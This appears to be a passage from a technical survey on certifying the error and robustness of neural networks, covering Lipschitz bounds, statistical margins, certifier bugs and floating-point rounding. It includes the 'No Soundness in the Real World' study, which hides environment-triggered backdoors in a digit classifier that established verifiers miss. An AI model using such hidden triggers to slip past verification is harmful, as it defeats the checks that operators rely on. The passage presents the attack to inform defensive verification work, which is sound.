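Samples rarely form a grid. Novello, Gauchy and colleagues, in *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for Lipschitz approximators, application to Scientific ML*, use Voronoi cells instead. The cell of a sample contains all inputs that are closer to it than to any other sample. If the farthest point of the cell is at distance rᵢ, the error anywhere in the cell is at most

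|y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + (L_y + L_f)·rᵢ.

The largest of these values bounds the error over the whole domain. On two test functions with two inputs each, the bounds were 13% and 26% above the largest errors found by dense sampling.

The time needed to compute the cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Novello and colleagues also tested a network that predicts the temperature on a heated surface from four boundary temperatures and two coordinates. With 20,000 samples, the calculation took more than 3,000 seconds, and the bound was far above the largest observed error of 0.17. In six dimensions, a grid of 20,000 points has only about five values per input.

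Their second method needs no cells. Because the network can be run at any input, its output at x can be compared directly with the true value at a sample:

|y(x) − f(x)| ≤ L_y·‖x − xᵢ‖ + |y(xᵢ) − f(x)|.

This bound is never larger than the first one for the same sample. In the example with g, the output at (1, 0.05) is 0.025, so the bound there falls from 0.125 to 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. An optimiser then searches for the input with the largest bound by repeatedly splitting the domain. It can stop at any time and still return a valid limit, provided L_y is correct. For a network that estimates the braking distance of a landing aircraft, the search converged quickly to a limit close to the worst error in the training data.

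A verifier can also work on the prediction error region by region. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes such a method from Collins Aerospace:

1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere inside. The solver uses abstract interpretation, which computes with whole sets of values, such as intervals.
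3. Where the proof fails, add data, divide the region further and try again.

This adds new data only where the proof needs it. Collins used the method to verify an avionics function, but it is meant for functions with few inputs and known limits on each. The proof also has to restrict how the true function can vary between data points, so it still depends on how well L_y is known.

### What a sample of radii shows about new inputs

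An engineer who cannot cover the whole domain can compute the radius at many test inputs and study how the values are distributed. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise the distribution by a low quantile. If the permitted failure rate is 5%, the robustness margin is the radius that 95% of inputs meet or exceed.

Radii at randomly drawn test points can support a statistical claim about new inputs without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the engineer draws 59 inputs independently from those the system will meet in operation. If the smallest of their radii is 0.05, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of new inputs have a radius of 0.05 or more, because the probability that all 59 draws miss the lowest 5% of radii is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The claim also holds with certified radii in place of exact ones, but it is then more cautious. Raising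 the share of new inputs covered from 95% to 99.9%, at the same confidence, takes 2,995 test inputs.

Assuming that the radii follow a particular distribution reduces the number that must be computed. Bosman and colleagues found that the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed) for 11 of the 12 networks that classified digits. Using this assumption, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 radii to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, compared with at least 200 without it. But the radii did not fit a log-normal distribution for most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained to resist attacks, and safety applications are likely to use such networks. These results are all for classifiers.

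Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images, which suggests that new images from the same source would have a similar distribution of radii. This finding does not cover inputs from a different source, such as flights in a climate missing from the data. The distribution also gives only the overall share of inputs that fail, and failures may be concentrated in one part of the domain. In the aircraft-stress study, nearly all violations involved predicted stresses above 10, so violations would be far more common in a fleet that often carries heavy loads than the overall share suggests.

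*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows in theory that verified regions can tighten a statistical bound on a network's error. The gain depends on how likely new inputs are to fall in those regions. A thousand balls of radius 0.05 fill at most 1% of a five-dimensional unit cube, so the gain would be small if inputs were spread evenly.

### Bugs in the certifier

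The certifier that wrongly reported 98.42% of digit images as correct and robust had a bug in its calculation of Lipschitz constants. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) exposed the bug by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next. This leaves a ReLU network's output essentially unchanged, but it made the certifier's Lipschitz constants far too small. Attacks then succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images despite their certificates. Rounding could also make the certifier return a constant of zero for networks with tiny weights.

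Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code written in it. The certifier computes the Lipschitz constants once, then uses them to check each output. All its calculations use exact fractions, so rounding inside the certifier cannot invalidate a result.

Such proofs depend on their assumptions. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides the input space, but assumes that the program that checks each region is correct. The proof by Tobler and colleagues assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

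### How rounding breaks a correct certificate

With a tolerance of 0.2, the exact radius of g at (1, 0) is 0.4. A program that runs g in 32-bit arithmetic can still violate the tolerance inside that ball. Take the input (1, x₂), where x₂ is the 32-bit number closest to 0.39999995:

1. Neuron P should output about 1.39999995, but the nearest 32-bit number is 1.39999998.
2. Neuron Q should output about 1.19999997, but the nearest 32-bit number is 1.19999993.
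3. The difference is 0.20000005, which is above the tolerance. The exact output is 0.19999997.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found similar counterexamples for the verified certifier. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the radius, but this slack may not cover rounding errors near the decision boundary, where a classifier's margin shrinks to zero and the rounding error does not. Murray searched along the line between two differently classified images for a point whose certificate reached just across the boundary. The perturbations were far too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit arithmetic.

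A regression network with a fixed tolerance is less exposed, because rounding matters only if the output change nearly uses up the tolerance.

### Allowing for rounding errors

Murray's correction subtracts the largest possible rounding errors from the margin. The same argument works for a tolerance. If E₀ bounds the rounding error at the reference input and E_B bounds it anywhere in the ball, the certified radius becomes

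(δ − E₀ − E_B)/L,

provided that E_B covers a ball at least this large. Murray computes the bounds layer by layer:

1. Bound the size of the numbers that enter the layer, and check that no result can exceed the largest number the format can store.
2. Multiply the error from the previous layers by slightly more than the layer's norm.
3. Add the new rounding error, which grows with the number of inputs to the layer and the size of the numbers.

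ReLU adds no rounding error because it only compares a number with zero. Murray's proof does not cover activations such as tanh, whose computed values must be rounded.

For g, the only rounding errors near (1, 0) come from two additions, so the corrected radius is easy to calculate. Float16 and bfloat16 are both 16-bit formats, but bfloat16 has fewer digits and a wider range than float16.

| Format | Largest relative error per operation | Rounding error in g | Corrected radius of g |
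|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.4 − 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3999997 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.398 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.384 |

Rounding a sensor reading to one of these formats before it reaches the network introduces an input error, which the required radius η should include.

The allowance is larger for networks with many inputs and layers. Murray tested three classifiers with 8 to 12 hidden layers in 32-bit arithmetic:

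| Images | Perturbation size (ℓ2) | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, 32-bit | Average increase in required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
| Small photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The corrected certifier rejected every counterexample and took at most 1.4 milliseconds per image on average. The large loss for photographs comes mainly from worst-case bounds that assume all rounding errors add up. Before deployment, Murray can measure the error at the reference input instead of bounding it, by comparing the network's outputs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and adding the tiny worst-case error of the 64-bit run. With this change, 25.57% of photographs were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 35.95% in exact arithmetic. The errors elsewhere in the ball still need a worst-case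 bound, because there are too many inputs to measure.

In float16, the method certified no test images. It is unsuitable for bfloat16 because the bounds grow too quickly once the number of inputs to a layer times the relative error reaches 1. For 784 inputs, this product is about 3 in bfloat16 and 0.4 in float16. The method therefore cannot yet provide a useful correction for the engineers who most need one, those who use 16-bit arithmetic to save power.

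### When the result depends on the hardware

The order of additions also affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives the correct result, 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a digit classifier by adding neurons that detect the precision or the order of additions and change the classifier's answers in some environments. One version classified 98.11% of images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

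They then tested ten configurations of established verifiers, including β-CROWN, on several versions of the network. Every configuration missed at least two of the backdoors. Of the two that all of them missed, one was never triggered in the eight environments tested, but changing the precision was enough to trigger the other. These networks contain huge weights that cancel almost exactly, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce, so the attack matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier.

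Verifying the program code directly would cover these floating-point details, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools for doing this do not scale well to large networks. It also gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in its 32-bit version. A proof that a regression network's prediction always rises with an input can therefore fail in the deployed program.

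According to Szász and colleagues, verifiers that propagate bounds are sound for a deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, a worst-case allowance for rounding is more suitable, because the standard limit on the rounding error of a sum holds for any order of additions. The huge weights of the backdoored networks would make this allowance so large that certification would correctly fail. Murray's proof does not explicitly cover runtime details that depart from standard floating-point arithmetic, so an engineer would still have to check those for the processor and library in use.
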